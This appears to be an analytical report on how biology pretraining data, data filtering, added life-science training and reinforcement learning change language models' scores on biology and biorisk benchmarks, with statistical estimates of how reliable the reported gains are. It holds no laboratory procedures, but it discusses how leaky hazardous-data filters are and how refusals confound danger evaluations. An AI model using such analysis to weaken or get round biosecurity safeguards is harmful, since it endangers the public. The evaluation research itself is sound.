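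Models trained with another of Anthropic's filters scored slightly higher on the WMDP questions than models trained with no filter. This filter added a second check by a larger model, which had been the most accurate of the classifiers on artificial test documents. A developer's statement that it filtered hazardous biology from its data therefore shows little about the effect on scores unless the developer also measured that effect.

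### Why halving the data may not show

Suppose that a biology score rises by the same number of points each time the amount of relevant text grows tenfold. If that number is 10, then

score = a + 10 × log₁₀(amount of biology text),

where *a* covers everything else about the model. This is only a sketch, and it fails at the extremes, since a score can't fall far below guessing or rise above 100%. But it shows how differently the two kinds of experiment should turn out.

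| Biology text that remains | Change in score |
|---|---|
| 75% | −1.2 points |
| 50% | −3 points |
| 10% | −10 points |
| 2% | −17 points |

If half of all the biology text was in the datasets that OpenAI halved, the model still read 75% of that text and would lose about one point. The last row is for a filter that catches 98% of its target, as O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter did on labelled test documents.

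Ten points per tenfold change in relevant text is probably a high estimate for a small model. If the strong filter left 2% of that text, its 7.6-point effect on multiple-choice questions implies about 4.5 points per tenfold change and 1.3 points for a halving. The version without visible options implies at least 7 points per tenfold change and at least 2 for a halving. These are minimums because the filtered model was already guessing, so its score could not fall further.

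Biology tests have too few questions to detect differences of this size. If two equally skilled models each answer *n* questions and get about half right, luck will separate their scores by up to 1.96 × √(0.5/*n*) in 95% of comparisons. The first four tests below appear in the gpt-oss paper.

| Test | Questions | Gap that would stand out from luck |
|---|---|---|
| TroubleshootingBench | 52 | 19 points |
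| World Class Bio | 70 | 17 points |
| VCT, text-only questions | 101 | 14 points |
| SecureBio's test of molecular biology methods | 200 | 10 points |
| WMDP biology without the 405 guessable questions | 868 | 5 points |

These margins are somewhat too wide, because both models take the same test and tend to miss the same questions. If their results on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5, the margins shrink by about 30%, to 14 points for TroubleshootingBench and 7 for the 200-question test. Averaging several tests narrows them further. But a developer would still need about 2,100 questions, by the simple formula, to detect a three-point loss. OpenAI's result is therefore evidence that halving the data doesn't have a very large effect, but it can't distinguish a small effect from none.

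Halving and filtering also leave different documents. When a developer keeps a random half of its biology papers, some papers remain on almost every topic, and important facts tend to appear in more than one paper. A filter aimed at a topic removes nearly all the documents that state a given fact about it.

*Bergson* (2026), a paper about software for tracing a model's skills to its training data, includes a case study on biology. The researchers took a model from O'Brien and colleagues whose training data had been strongly filtered, and trained it on 130 million more tokens, mostly from the papers that the WMDP makers had collected. They then estimated which of these tokens had contributed most to its performance on WMDP's biology questions. Removing those tokens raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by 0.062, compared with only 0.003 for tokens removed at random, even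 though most of the text was about the tested subject.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found more direct evidence that the first documents matter most. They trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to filter out the Spanish. When even a few Spanish stories got past the filter, the model quickly got better at predicting Spanish. This fits the steep start of the logarithmic curve, though the experiment tested a language rather than a branch of biology.

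At the sketch's rate of ten points per tenfold change in biology text, doubling the text would add three points, and a 15-point rise would take about 32 times as much text. A developer is therefore unlikely to produce a large jump just by adding more papers of the kind it already has. It could gain more by adding text on topics that were nearly absent before.

### A larger model gets more from the same text

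A score that would collapse without biology text didn't necessarily rise because of new biology text. The clearest demonstration comes from models trained on protein sequences instead of words. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. They trained some on all the proteins in a large database and others on the same database without the viral proteins.

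In one of their tests, the researchers had models predict how mutations affect a protein. They scored the predictions by rank correlation with laboratory measurements, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. The table shows how much the score rose from the smallest model to the largest.

| | Viral proteins | Other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all proteins | +0.196 | +0.232 |
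| Trained without viral proteins | +0.071 | +0.231 |

The models in the first row all trained on the same data, so the whole rise of 0.196 came from making the model larger. Without viral proteins in the data, the rise was only 36% as large (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%), so nearly two thirds of the gain from scale depended on having those proteins in the data.

Including viral proteins raised this score by 0.124 for the largest protein model but made almost no difference for the smallest. The invented table of four models earlier showed the same interaction, with biology data helping the larger model more.

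Someone who ran only the ablation on the largest model would find that the viral data mattered a great deal, and might credit the rise in scores to a decision to collect that data, when the developer had only trained a bigger model. To explain a rise between two generations of a commercial model, we need to know both how the biology data changed between them and how removing that data would affect the scores.

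Most of the loss came from one virus family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models had predicted best. Two other families showed almost no loss. If the researchers had tested only those two, they would have concluded that viral data hardly mattered.

The effect of removing training data also depends on scale in text models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) followed up Anthropic's work by removing medical text, a harmless substitute for dangerous material, from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. For their largest models, an unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the filtered one with about 30 times less computation when they had removed whole documents, and over 7,000 times less when they had removed individual medical tokens wherever they appeared. Both factors grew with model size.

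The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Their scores on general biology questions fell slightly when the researchers filtered by token, and their other science scores did not change. Medicine evidently overlaps with the rest of biology, but the remaining biology text did little to make up for the missing medical text.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the range of sizes to 5 billion weights. They mainly wanted to confine specialist knowledge to removable parts of a model, but they also trained ordinary filtered models for comparison. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subjects again widened with size. In their experiment with 800-million-weight models, virology made up about 40 million tokens, equal to about 0.25% of the 16 billion tokens of general text. A subject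 can therefore matter to a model's skills even if it barely shows up in a summary of the training data.

### Knowledge tests and troubleshooting tests

The filtering experiments on text models mostly tested them on factual questions or on predicting text. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss mostly covered finding mistakes in laboratory work and practical know-how. This difference may be another reason OpenAI saw no effect, but none of these studies trained a matched pair of models and gave both a troubleshooting test.

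Small models can't diagnose a failed experiment, so they can't show how filtering affects that skill. Rathi and Radford found that their models below 1.8 billion weights were too weak to show an effect of filtering even on multiple-choice medical exams. A model that can diagnose a failed experiment is far more expensive to train, and the comparison requires training it twice, with and without filtering.

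Troubleshooting may depend less on specialist text. A model that knows ordinary laboratory biology and reasons carefully may be able to work out what went wrong in a procedure it has never read about, and neither halving nor filtering removes ordinary laboratory biology. There is a loose parallel in the protein models. At the two largest sizes, removing viral proteins from the training data hurt predictions of how well a mutated viral protein functions more than predictions of how stable it is. That may be because stability depends on physical rules that a model can learn from any protein.

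The opposite is also plausible, because practical know-how rarely appears in print and a model may learn a particular trick from only a few documents. If a filter removes those documents, better reasoning may not recover the trick. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours, and researchers don't yet fully understand how training data relates to the capabilities that emerge. Troubleshooting is partly knowledge and partly a way of working, so this finding doesn't settle how well filtering would work on it.

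O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models then did well because they could read the answer. A developer that tests its models with web search will therefore see less effect from missing pretraining text in both kinds of test, at least for facts easy to find online.

### From small models to frontier models

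I expect the direction of these results to hold for frontier models, because even a large model should do worse on factual questions about a specialist topic if it has read almost nothing about it. I am much less certain about the size of the effect.

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens. OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion for GPT-6 Astra, at least 18 times as many, in the training-data summary that European law requires. The O'Brien models also had none of the later reinforcement learning that teaches a frontier model to reason at length, and almost no biology text generated by an earlier model. In a frontier model, either the reinforcement learning or the generated text might make up for some of the missing biology text.

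If the trend with model size continues, completely removing a topic would do more damage to a frontier model than to a small one. But the largest text model in these scaling experiments had 5 billion weights, and the trend is in how well models predict text, which may not translate into test scores. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, Anthropic's summary of the work by Roland and colleagues, gives similar warnings and adds that some hazardous skills may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

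Complete removal is also harder at frontier scale. Suppose a developer applied a filter that catches 98% of hazardous documents to 10 trillion tokens with the same mix of subjects as the 550 billion. The 2% it missed would amount to about 36% of all the hazardous text in the smaller, unfiltered collection. By the logarithmic sketch, a model that read that much instead of all of it would score only four or five points lower. Rathi and Radford did find that filtering became more effective as models grew, even though their filter made mistakes, but their largest model was small enough to train on eight graphics processors.

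## What happened when a developer added biology training to a finished model?

In June 2026 OpenAI trained its finished model GPT-5.5 further on life-science data and released the result as GPT-Rosalind-5.5. OpenAI published scores for both models on ten biology tests, which makes them the closest thing to a public matched pair among frontier models.

The match isn't exact, because OpenAI changed two things. It added "training data related to beneficial life sciences capability" and trained the new model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. It doesn't say how much data it added, or whether the data was text, worked examples or reinforcement-learning tasks.

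### The scores

The first four tests below cover research work that OpenAI designed GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to do better. OpenAI uses the other six to judge how dangerous a model is. GPT-5.5 Pro, the version of GPT-5.5 that uses about ten times as much computation per answer, took only those six.

| Test (scores in %) | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Change | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | 25.1 | 27.5 | +2.4 | – |
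| Genebench (analysis of genomic data) | 20.4 | 21.6 | +1.2 | – |
| LifeSciBench (tasks from working scientists) | 58.8 | 63.4 | +4.6 | – |
| Labwork Bench (how changes to a procedure affect its result) | 55.8 | 63.2 | +7.4 | – |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 37.3 | 36.4 | −0.9 | 36.73 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 44.1 | 53.31 | +9.2 | 49.58 |
| Biorisk knowledge (the Gryphon questions) | 78.3 | 81.1 | +2.8 | 81.67 |
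| Virology troubleshooting | 53.7 | 51.2 | −2.5 | 55.34 |
| Protein binding | 0.4 | 3.13 | +2.7 | 0.0 |
| DNA design | 13.82 | 13.64 | −0.2 | 16.5 |

The average gain was 3.9 points on the four research tests and 1.9 points on the six danger tests. Averaging such different tests is crude, but the larger gain on the research tests fits what OpenAI intended the training to do.

OpenAI says that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 met or exceeded GPT-5.5 on every danger test except virology troubleshooting, but its own tables also show slightly lower scores on the DNA test and ProtocolQA. The DNA scores correspond to 75 successes out of 550 prompts for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and 76 for GPT-5.5, and the ProtocolQA gap is about one question out of 108. OpenAI may have regarded these as ties, which would be reasonable, but then the gain in biorisk knowledge is also close to a tie, since 2.8 points on 60 questions is fewer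 than two questions.

The protein-binding score rose almost eightfold, but it is probably the least informative of the ten results. Someone who guessed that only one of the five candidate proteins binds to the target, and picked that one at random, would be right 20% of the time. Both models scored far below 20% even with four attempts at each problem, which suggests that they usually named the wrong number of proteins. Training that only made a model name a single candidate more often would therefore raise the score without adding any knowledge of proteins.

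### How certain is the nine-point gain?

The gain on TroubleshootingBench is the largest of the ten and the most relevant to danger, because the test covers practical know-how that isn't available online. It is also the most likely to be partly luck, since chance tends to enlarge the biggest of ten differences.

The test has three questions on each of 52 protocols, or 156 in total. (The calculation for gpt-oss in the previous section used a count of 52.) If the two models' results were unrelated, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be

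√[(0.533 × 0.467 + 0.441 × 0.559) / 156] = 5.6 points.

The 95% interval would then run from a loss of about two points to a gain of about 20. The models' shared mistakes narrow this interval, as in the previous section, but asking three questions about one protocol widens it, because a model that has learned how that procedure works may improve on all three at once. The correlations in the table are assumptions, because OpenAI hasn't published the results needed to calculate them.

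| Assumption | Standard error | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|
| The models' results are unrelated | 5.6 points | −1.8 to 20.3 |
| The models tend to miss the same questions (correlation 0.5) | 4.0 points | 1.4 to 17.0 |
| As above, and changes on questions about the same protocol are also correlated (0.3) | 5.0 points | −0.7 to 19.1 |

These intervals are probably somewhat too wide. A score of 44.1% would mean 68.8 correct answers out of 156, so OpenAI must have averaged several attempts. Averaging removes some of the luck, but not the luck in which 52 protocols the experts happened to contribute.

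Question-level results would largely settle whether the gain of about 14 questions was luck. Suppose GPT-Rosalind-5.5 got 14 questions right that GPT-5.5 had missed, and missed none that GPT-5.5 had got right. If the models were equally skilled, all 14 differences would favor the same model about once in 8,000 comparisons. If GPT-Rosalind-5.5 instead gained 46 questions and lost 32, the net gain would still be 14, but a difference at least that large would occur by luck about once in seven comparisons. OpenAI could publish which questions each model answered correctly, identified only by number and protocol, without revealing the questions.

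GPT-Rosalind-5.5 also gained 7.4 points on Labwork Bench, which likewise draws on real laboratory procedures and unpublished data. OpenAI doesn't give the number of questions, so the gain's margin of error is unknown, but similar gains on two separate tests are more convincing than a gain on one.

ProtocolQA seems to contradict them, because it also tests troubleshooting and the score fell slightly. But with 108 questions and a correlation of 0.5 between the models, its margin of error is about nine points either way, so the test could easily have missed a real gain of five or even eight points. That may be enough to explain the discrepancy, though the difference in material could also contribute. ProtocolQA uses published procedures with glaring errors, while TroubleshootingBench uses private ones with subtler errors.

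The extra training probably improved the model's practical troubleshooting, but the size of the improvement is much less certain. A true gain of three or four points would fit the results about as well as a gain of 12.

### Extra training against extra computation

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, with a setting that uses "parallel test time compute", meaning it pursues several lines of reasoning at once before it answers. The two therefore had the same biology training. Yet GPT-5.5 Pro scored 49.58% on TroubleshootingBench, 5.5 points higher than GPT-5.5. That is about 60% of what GPT-Rosalind-5.5 gained from the extra training.

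The 60% is a rough figure because both gains have wide margins of error. But the pattern is similar across all six danger tests, where extra computation raised scores by an average of 2.0 points and the extra training raised them by 1.9.

More computation can't put new facts into a model's weights, so if GPT-5.5 Pro solves a problem that GPT-5.5 fails, without looking anything up, GPT-5.5 already had the necessary knowledge but didn't use it reliably. The biology training may likewise have taught the model to apply knowledge it already had. It may also have supplied new knowledge and helped with a different set of questions. The total scores fit both accounts, but question-level results could help tell them apart. If GPT-Rosalind-5.5 gained mostly on the questions that GPT-5.5 Pro also gained on, better use of existing knowledge would be the likelier explanation.

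Much longer reasoning doesn't explain why GPT-Rosalind-5.5 did better on the four research tests. By OpenAI's reported averages, it produced 31% fewer tokens on Genebench, 7% fewer in medicinal chemistry, 5% fewer on Labwork Bench and 3% more on LifeSciBench. OpenAI gives no such figures for the danger tests, so an outsider can't rule out longer reasoning on TroubleshootingBench.

The results for training and computation fit in a table with four entries, like the earlier invented table for scale and biology data, but one entry is missing.

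| TroubleshootingBench score (%) | Standard computation | About ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 44.1 | 49.58 |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | 53.31 | Not published |

If GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored about 59% with the extra computation, the two gains would add up, and the training would have contributed something that extra reasoning could not. If it stayed near 53%, the training would mostly have reduced how much reasoning the model needed. OpenAI could measure this score without any further training.

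OpenAI also says that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 "expectedly underperforms" GPT-5.5 Pro on the danger tests because it received no specific training in virology or the creation of biological threats. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 did worse on four of the six tests, but better on TroubleshootingBench and protein binding.

### Did the new model know more or refuse less?

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 could have scored higher than GPT-5.5 without knowing any more biology, because OpenAI trained it to refuse fewer questions. If GPT-5.5 were just as skilled but refused 17% of the TroubleshootingBench questions (about 27 of 156), its score would fall from 53.3% to 44.1%, and refusals would account for the entire gap.

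Some evidence supports this possibility. Infobae reports that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 refused only 1.8% of the Gryphon questions, compared with 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's comparison of Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6, which have identical weights, showed that differences in refusals can change a raw score by 15 points. Models can also lose marks without openly refusing. When SecureBio tested pre-release OpenAI checkpoints in open-ended conversations, the checkpoints regularly gave safer, less detailed answers to questions with possible harmful uses. A grader would mark such an answer wrong on a test that asks for a specific correction to a procedure.

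But the virology scores suggest that refusals weren't the main cause. Virology questions should trigger refusals at least as often as general laboratory questions. If GPT-5.5 had refused 17% of them, an equally skilled model that refused none would have scored about 65%. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 51.2%, below GPT-5.5. Refusals could explain the gain on TroubleshootingBench only if GPT-5.5 refused far more often there than on the virology test, or if the extra training made the model much worse at virology.

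The second possibility is unlikely, but the first could be true. On the virology test the model chooses from listed answers, while on TroubleshootingBench it writes its own. A model trained to withhold practical instructions may be more likely to choose a listed answer than to write out a correction.

The small gain on the Gryphon questions is weaker evidence. OpenAI asks each of those questions 32 times and scores the most common answer, so occasional refusals barely affect the result. If a model refuses a different 17% of questions on each attempt, its correct answers will still outnumber its refusals on most of the questions it can answer. On a test that scores each attempt separately, the same refusals would lose it 17% of its marks.

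To separate the two causes, OpenAI would need to test a version of GPT-5.5 with no biology refusals and no added biology data. It has since produced a similar version of a later model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests on several variants of one checkpoint, including an unreleased variant with no biological safeguards inside or outside the model. If OpenAI gave a comparable variant of GPT-5.5 the same ten tests, any remaining gap would be due to the added training data, not refusals.

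SecureBio's work also shows that a model's refusals can change easily while its knowledge stays roughly the same. An early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests on one safety test when OpenAI had switched off the external filters. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them.

### Did ordinary biology training improve virology skill?

OpenAI says it didn't "specifically" train GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on virology. If that's true, comparing the two models tests whether training on useful biology also improves more dangerous skills.

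The virology score fell by 2.5 points, so the other biology training didn't appear to improve it, but this estimate is again imprecise. OpenAI doesn't give the number of questions. If there were about as many as the 322 in the Virology Capabilities Test, and the two models' results had a correlation of 0.5, the true change could be anything from a loss of eight points to a gain of three. This makes a large spillover from other biology training unlikely, at least for this kind of question, though a small one remains possible.

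The word "specifically" also leaves open whether the training data covered viruses. Data on drug discovery or gene therapy can include a good deal about them, even if nobody chose it for that reason.

TroubleshootingBench could provide more evidence, because its protocols come from specialists in virology, genetics, microbiology and protein engineering. If GPT-Rosalind-5.5 improved as much on the virology protocols as on the others, its training in harmless biology probably carried over to virology. This evidence would be weak, though, because if the four fields contributed equally, each would have only 39 questions and a margin of error of about 16 points.

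For a safety assessment, whether the model became more useful for dangerous work matters more than whether its training data mentioned viruses. Finding and fixing errors in unpublished procedures is useful in almost any laboratory, including one where people intend harm. OpenAI classed both GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as High capability in biology and chemistry, one level below Critical in its framework, so the extra training didn't move the model into a new category.

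### The first and latest GPT-Rosalind models

OpenAI released the first GPT-Rosalind in April 2026. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* cites Joy Jiao, OpenAI's life sciences research lead, as saying the company designed it to be better at fundamental reasoning in fields such as biochemistry and genomics. This version makes a poorer comparison than its successor because OpenAI didn't name the model it started from. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches AI model GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says only that OpenAI built it on its "newest internal models".

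OpenAI compared the first GPT-Rosalind with GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.5 came out within about a week of it, so the model it was built from, which OpenAI didn't name, may have been closer to GPT-5.5. In that case, any gain over GPT-5.4 would reflect both the biology training and general improvements made between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

The published gains were modest. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reports that GPT-Rosalind scored 75.1% on BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, and GPT-5.4 scored 73.2%. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.4 on six of the 11 tasks in LABBench2. If each task were a coin toss between the two models, GPT-Rosalind would win at least six half the time.

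The biggest improvement on LABBench2 was in CloningQA, which asks models to design a complete DNA-assembly procedure. Even this gain may reflect better use of tools rather than deeper knowledge of biology. OpenAI says it also improved the model's tool use, and Laurent and colleagues had found that tools removed much of the difference between models on DNA-sequence work.

OpenAI also advertised a test by Dyno Therapeutics on unpublished RNA sequences, in which the best of ten submissions from GPT-Rosalind ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at prediction. The result suggests that the model was very capable, but OpenAI gave no score for GPT-5.4 on this test, so outsiders can't tell from it whether biology training was the reason.

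When OpenAI moved the series to GPT-5.5 in June, Buntz (2026) asked in *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks* what customers would gain by using GPT-Rosalind instead of the default model. Jiao first cited deeper domain knowledge. That may be true, but the June scores don't distinguish deeper knowledge from better use of existing knowledge or from fewer refusals.

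In October, OpenAI retested GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to compare it with GPT-Rosalind-6. The new figures for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, as reported by Infobae, differ from those OpenAI published in June.

| Score (%) | GPT-Rosalind-5.5, June | GPT-Rosalind-5.5, October | GPT-Rosalind-6, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | 27.5 | 28.9 | 49.6 |
| Analysis of genomic data | 21.6 | 16.7 | 37.7 |
| Tasks from working scientists | 63.4 | 44.0 | 61.3 |

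The score on scientists' tasks fell by 19 points between the two publications, four times as much as the biology training had added to GPT-5.5's score in June. OpenAI may have changed the questions, the marking or the test settings. Whatever the reason, only scores from the same publication can safely be compared. Anyone who compared GPT-5.5's 58.8% from June with GPT-Rosalind-6's 61.3% from October would conclude that OpenAI had made almost no progress on these tasks.

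Measured within each publication, adding biology training to GPT-5.5 raised the three scores by 1.2 to 4.6 points, while moving from GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to GPT-Rosalind-6, which had no separate biology stage, raised them by 17 to 21. The changes in the test make a precise ratio meaningless, but a fourfold difference or more is hard to attribute to them alone. Whatever OpenAI changed between GPT-5.5 and Astra raised these scores far more than the biology stage it had added in June, though the changes may include biology training that OpenAI hasn't disclosed.

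### How much biology had GPT-5.5 already learned?

Comparing the June pair shows the effect of adding more biology training to GPT-5.5, but not how much of GPT-5.5's existing skill came from such training. Measuring that would require a version of GPT-5.5 trained without biology training.

A small gain doesn't show how much GPT-5.5's biology scores depend on biology-specific training. GPT-5.5 may have had little of that training, in which case the training adds little even to a model that lacks it and would be nearly irrelevant to GPT-5.5's scores. Or OpenAI may have already trained GPT-5.5 so thoroughly on biology that there wasn't much left to gain, in which case that earlier training could be essential to its scores.

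The gain from the June stage could depend heavily on how much biology text GPT-5.5 had already read, which OpenAI doesn't publish. In the previous section's logarithmic sketch, a score rises by ten points for every tenfold increase in relevant text. Suppose the June stage added the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of biology text. The score would rise by 10.4 points if the model had already read 1 billion comparable tokens, by 3.0 points if it had read 10 billion, and by only 0.4 if it had read 100 billion.

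There is also no comparison model that had extra training in another subject. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had more training than GPT-5.5, so some of the gain might have appeared even if the extra training had been in physics or programming. Scores outside biology would help to check this, because a similar five-point gain in programming would suggest that the extra training had improved the model generally. OpenAI says the two models have comparable abilities outside biology, which points towards an effect specific to biology, but it left out the scores for that reason.

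The June results are therefore most useful to someone deciding whether to train an existing model further on biology. They suggest a likely improvement in practical laboratory troubleshooting and small or uncertain gains elsewhere. They don't show what would happen if a developer left biology tasks out of its next model's training from the start.

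## Can reinforcement learning raise biology scores without biology tasks?

Reinforcement learning without any biology tasks would probably still raise a model's biology scores, because practice in one subject often improves a model's answers in others. It is much harder to say by how much, since researchers have run most of the open experiments on small models and usually report a single score for all the sciences. Part of the gain also comes from learning how to present an answer.

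### How reinforcement learning on checkable tasks works

Many of these experiments use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It compares a group of the model's answers to the same question, often eight or 16. A right answer typically earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0:

advantage of an answer = its reward − the group's average reward.

If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25, so training favours the right answers. (Some versions also divide by the spread of the rewards.) If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

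GRPO can therefore only reinforce what a model already does at least occasionally. If a model finds the right answer once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight attempts will include a right answer less than 1% of the time. On a four-option multiple-choice question, however, a model that guesses will be right at least once in eight attempts 90% of the time. Those correct guesses are rewarded even though they require no biology, and the model may learn little more than to pick an option and state it clearly.

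### What could carry over to biology

Many biology problems take several steps, so a small gain in reliability at each step can have a large effect on the score. A model that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time completes all ten in 60% of attempts. At 98% per step, it completes them in 82%. Training on mathematics and code gives a model practice in working through steps and checking the result. A model might also learn to search or run code while solving mathematics problems, then do the same on biology problems.

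Training on other subjects is less likely to help with biology facts. Practicing algebra won't teach a model which enzyme cuts a particular DNA sequence, and mathematics problems have even less to do with the unwritten know-how that the Virology Capabilities Test targets. But practice in another subject may help a model recall a fact that it read in pretraining and seldom retrieves.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found signs of both better recall and new skill. They trained models on Guru, a collection of 92,000 checkable problems in six fields, and measured how often at least one of many attempts was right. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, their smaller model no longer outperformed the untrained version when both had 64 attempts. Training had mostly made it more reliable at problems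 it could already sometimes solve. But the trained models could solve logic puzzles that the untrained ones could not, of a type that probably appears less often in pretraining text.

### Small models trained on biology

The effect of training on biology questions provides a comparison for judging how much training on other subjects helps. *BioAlchemy* (Hsu, Gökdemir and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn 77,700 research articles into 345,000 biology questions, mostly multiple-choice. It then used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 150,000 of them. The last column below shows OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the smaller version of gpt-oss, which did not have this training.

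| Test (scores in %) | Qwen3-8B | After biology training | Change | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 42.7 | 46.2 | +3.5 | 52.8 |
| SeqQA (DNA and protein sequences) | 8.4 | 22.3 | +13.9 | 18.1 |
| Cloning Scenarios (planning DNA assembly) | 5.8 | 15.2 | +9.4 | 7.3 |
| PubMedQA (conclusions of medical papers) | 69.0 | 68.3 | −0.7 | 72.8 |
| Biology questions in GPQA-Diamond | 42.6 | 62.1 | +19.5 | 55.8 |
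| Average | 33.7 | 42.8 | +9.1 | 41.4 |

SeqQA and Cloning Scenarios account for about half of the average gain. Both are multiple-choice tests, so a model that guessed among four or five options would score 20–25%, far above Qwen3-8B's starting scores. A model usually scores that far below guessing because it often gives no usable answer. One likely reason is that Hsu and colleagues cut off every answer, including the reasoning, at 4,096 tokens. They suggest that another reasoning model of similar size, which scored only 5% on the GPQA biology questions, needed more computation to reach an answer.

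Training used the same limit, which would teach a model to finish in time on any subject. Even after training, Qwen3-8B scored no better than random guessing on SeqQA and worse than guessing on Cloning Scenarios.

Most of the remaining gain comes from the GPQA biology questions. The published percentages fit a set of 19 questions, so the 19.5-point rise is fewer than four questions. By the formula used earlier for gpt-oss, two equally skilled models could differ by about 22 points on 19 questions by chance, even if they tend to miss the same ones. The gain on ProtocolQA, the test closest to practical laboratory work, is about four questions out of 108 and could also be due to chance.

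The biology training clearly raised the scores, but it may not have taught the model much biology. To find out, Hsu and colleagues would have needed to train the same model on as many mathematics questions under the same limits. They did try 29,000 biology questions from NVIDIA, which raised the SeqQA score by 12.0 points, compared with 10.3 points for 50,000 of their own. Both runs may have taught the same answering habits, or NVIDIA's questions may have suited the test better, because about 40% of them concern molecular biology, compared with 7% of Hsu and colleagues' questions.

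The training method made a larger difference. The model averaged 36.2% when Hsu and colleagues trained it to imitate another model's worked answers to their questions, and 40.4% when they used reinforcement learning on a set of the same size.

In an older experiment, practice on one particular test raised a small model's score. Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues (2024), in *Aviary*, gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, software for handling DNA sequences and trained it on 500 SeqQA questions. The model first imitated 2,841 successful solutions from a larger model. It then repeatedly attempted the questions and trained on its own successes. This second step, a simple form of reinforcement learning, added 14 points.

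Before this training, the small model solved 1% of SeqQA tasks. Afterward, its most common answer across 32 attempts was right on 86% of new questions. It beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, whenever both had the same tools and the same number of attempts. On LitQA2, which asks about findings in research papers, similar training raised the small model's score from 30% to 72%. It slightly outscored Claude when each had one attempt, but Claude did better when each model's most common answer over several attempts was used.

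Some of what the model learned was specific to the test. SeqQA counts positions in a DNA sequence from one, while the software counts from zero, so the model had to learn to convert between them. Narayanan and colleagues also found that the model did better on the training questions than on new ones, which suggests some overfitting. Their result shows that targeted practice can make a weak model outscore a strong one on a narrow, structured test, but not how much of the improvement came from knowledge of DNA.

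### Small models trained on other subjects

In their main transfer experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained separate copies of a model, each on 3,000 problems from one of Guru's fields. Scores in mathematics, code and science rose substantially after training in other fields. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting a program's output rose mainly after training in the same field. The researchers think this is because pretraining text contains far more mathematics, code and science. If they are right, general reinforcement learning raises biology scores by drawing on biology the model learned in pretraining.

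Cheng and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that scores rose only because models got better at following instructions. They continued each training run until scores levelled off, and they found the same pattern in a model with 32 billion weights, which followed instructions better from the start. But they tested transfer to science on only 200 questions from many subjects, with no separate score for biology. In mathematics and code, training on other fields raised scores less on harder tests. If the same is true in biology, such training would help least on difficult troubleshooting tests.

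They also compared their final models, trained on all six fields, with two mathematics-focused models that other groups had trained from the same starting points. Guru's science problems cover physics, chemistry and biology.

| GPQA-Diamond score (%) | 7 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Guru (six fields, including science) | 40.8 | 50.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (mathematics-focused) | 37.6 | 55.7 |
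| SimpleRL (mathematics-focused) | 36.0 | 46.5 |

At the larger size, the two mathematics-focused models scored nine points apart, with Guru between them. How a group trained its model apparently mattered at least as much as whether the training included science.

Researchers have also compared narrow training, often on mathematics alone, with broader training within single projects. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a model with 7 billion weights scored about two points lower on GPQA and two other knowledge tests when trained only on mathematics than when trained more broadly. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) reports similar GPQA-Diamond scores for training on checkable tasks alone and for training that added open-ended tasks. In *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), a mathematics stage raised scores in science and technical subjects, and a later stage covering several fields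 raised them further. These results suggest that a good part of the gain on science tests comes from general practice, and that adding science raises scores a little more.

None of this applies directly to biology, because only about a tenth of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions cover it. A model could gain five points on the whole test without answering any more biology questions correctly.

In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used only mathematics problems to train models to write and run Python code. They then tested the models on several subjects and reported biology separately. Biology performance rose during training, following the same trend as mathematics. The final model scored 80.8% in biology, the same as in philosophy and slightly below its 82.3% in physics.

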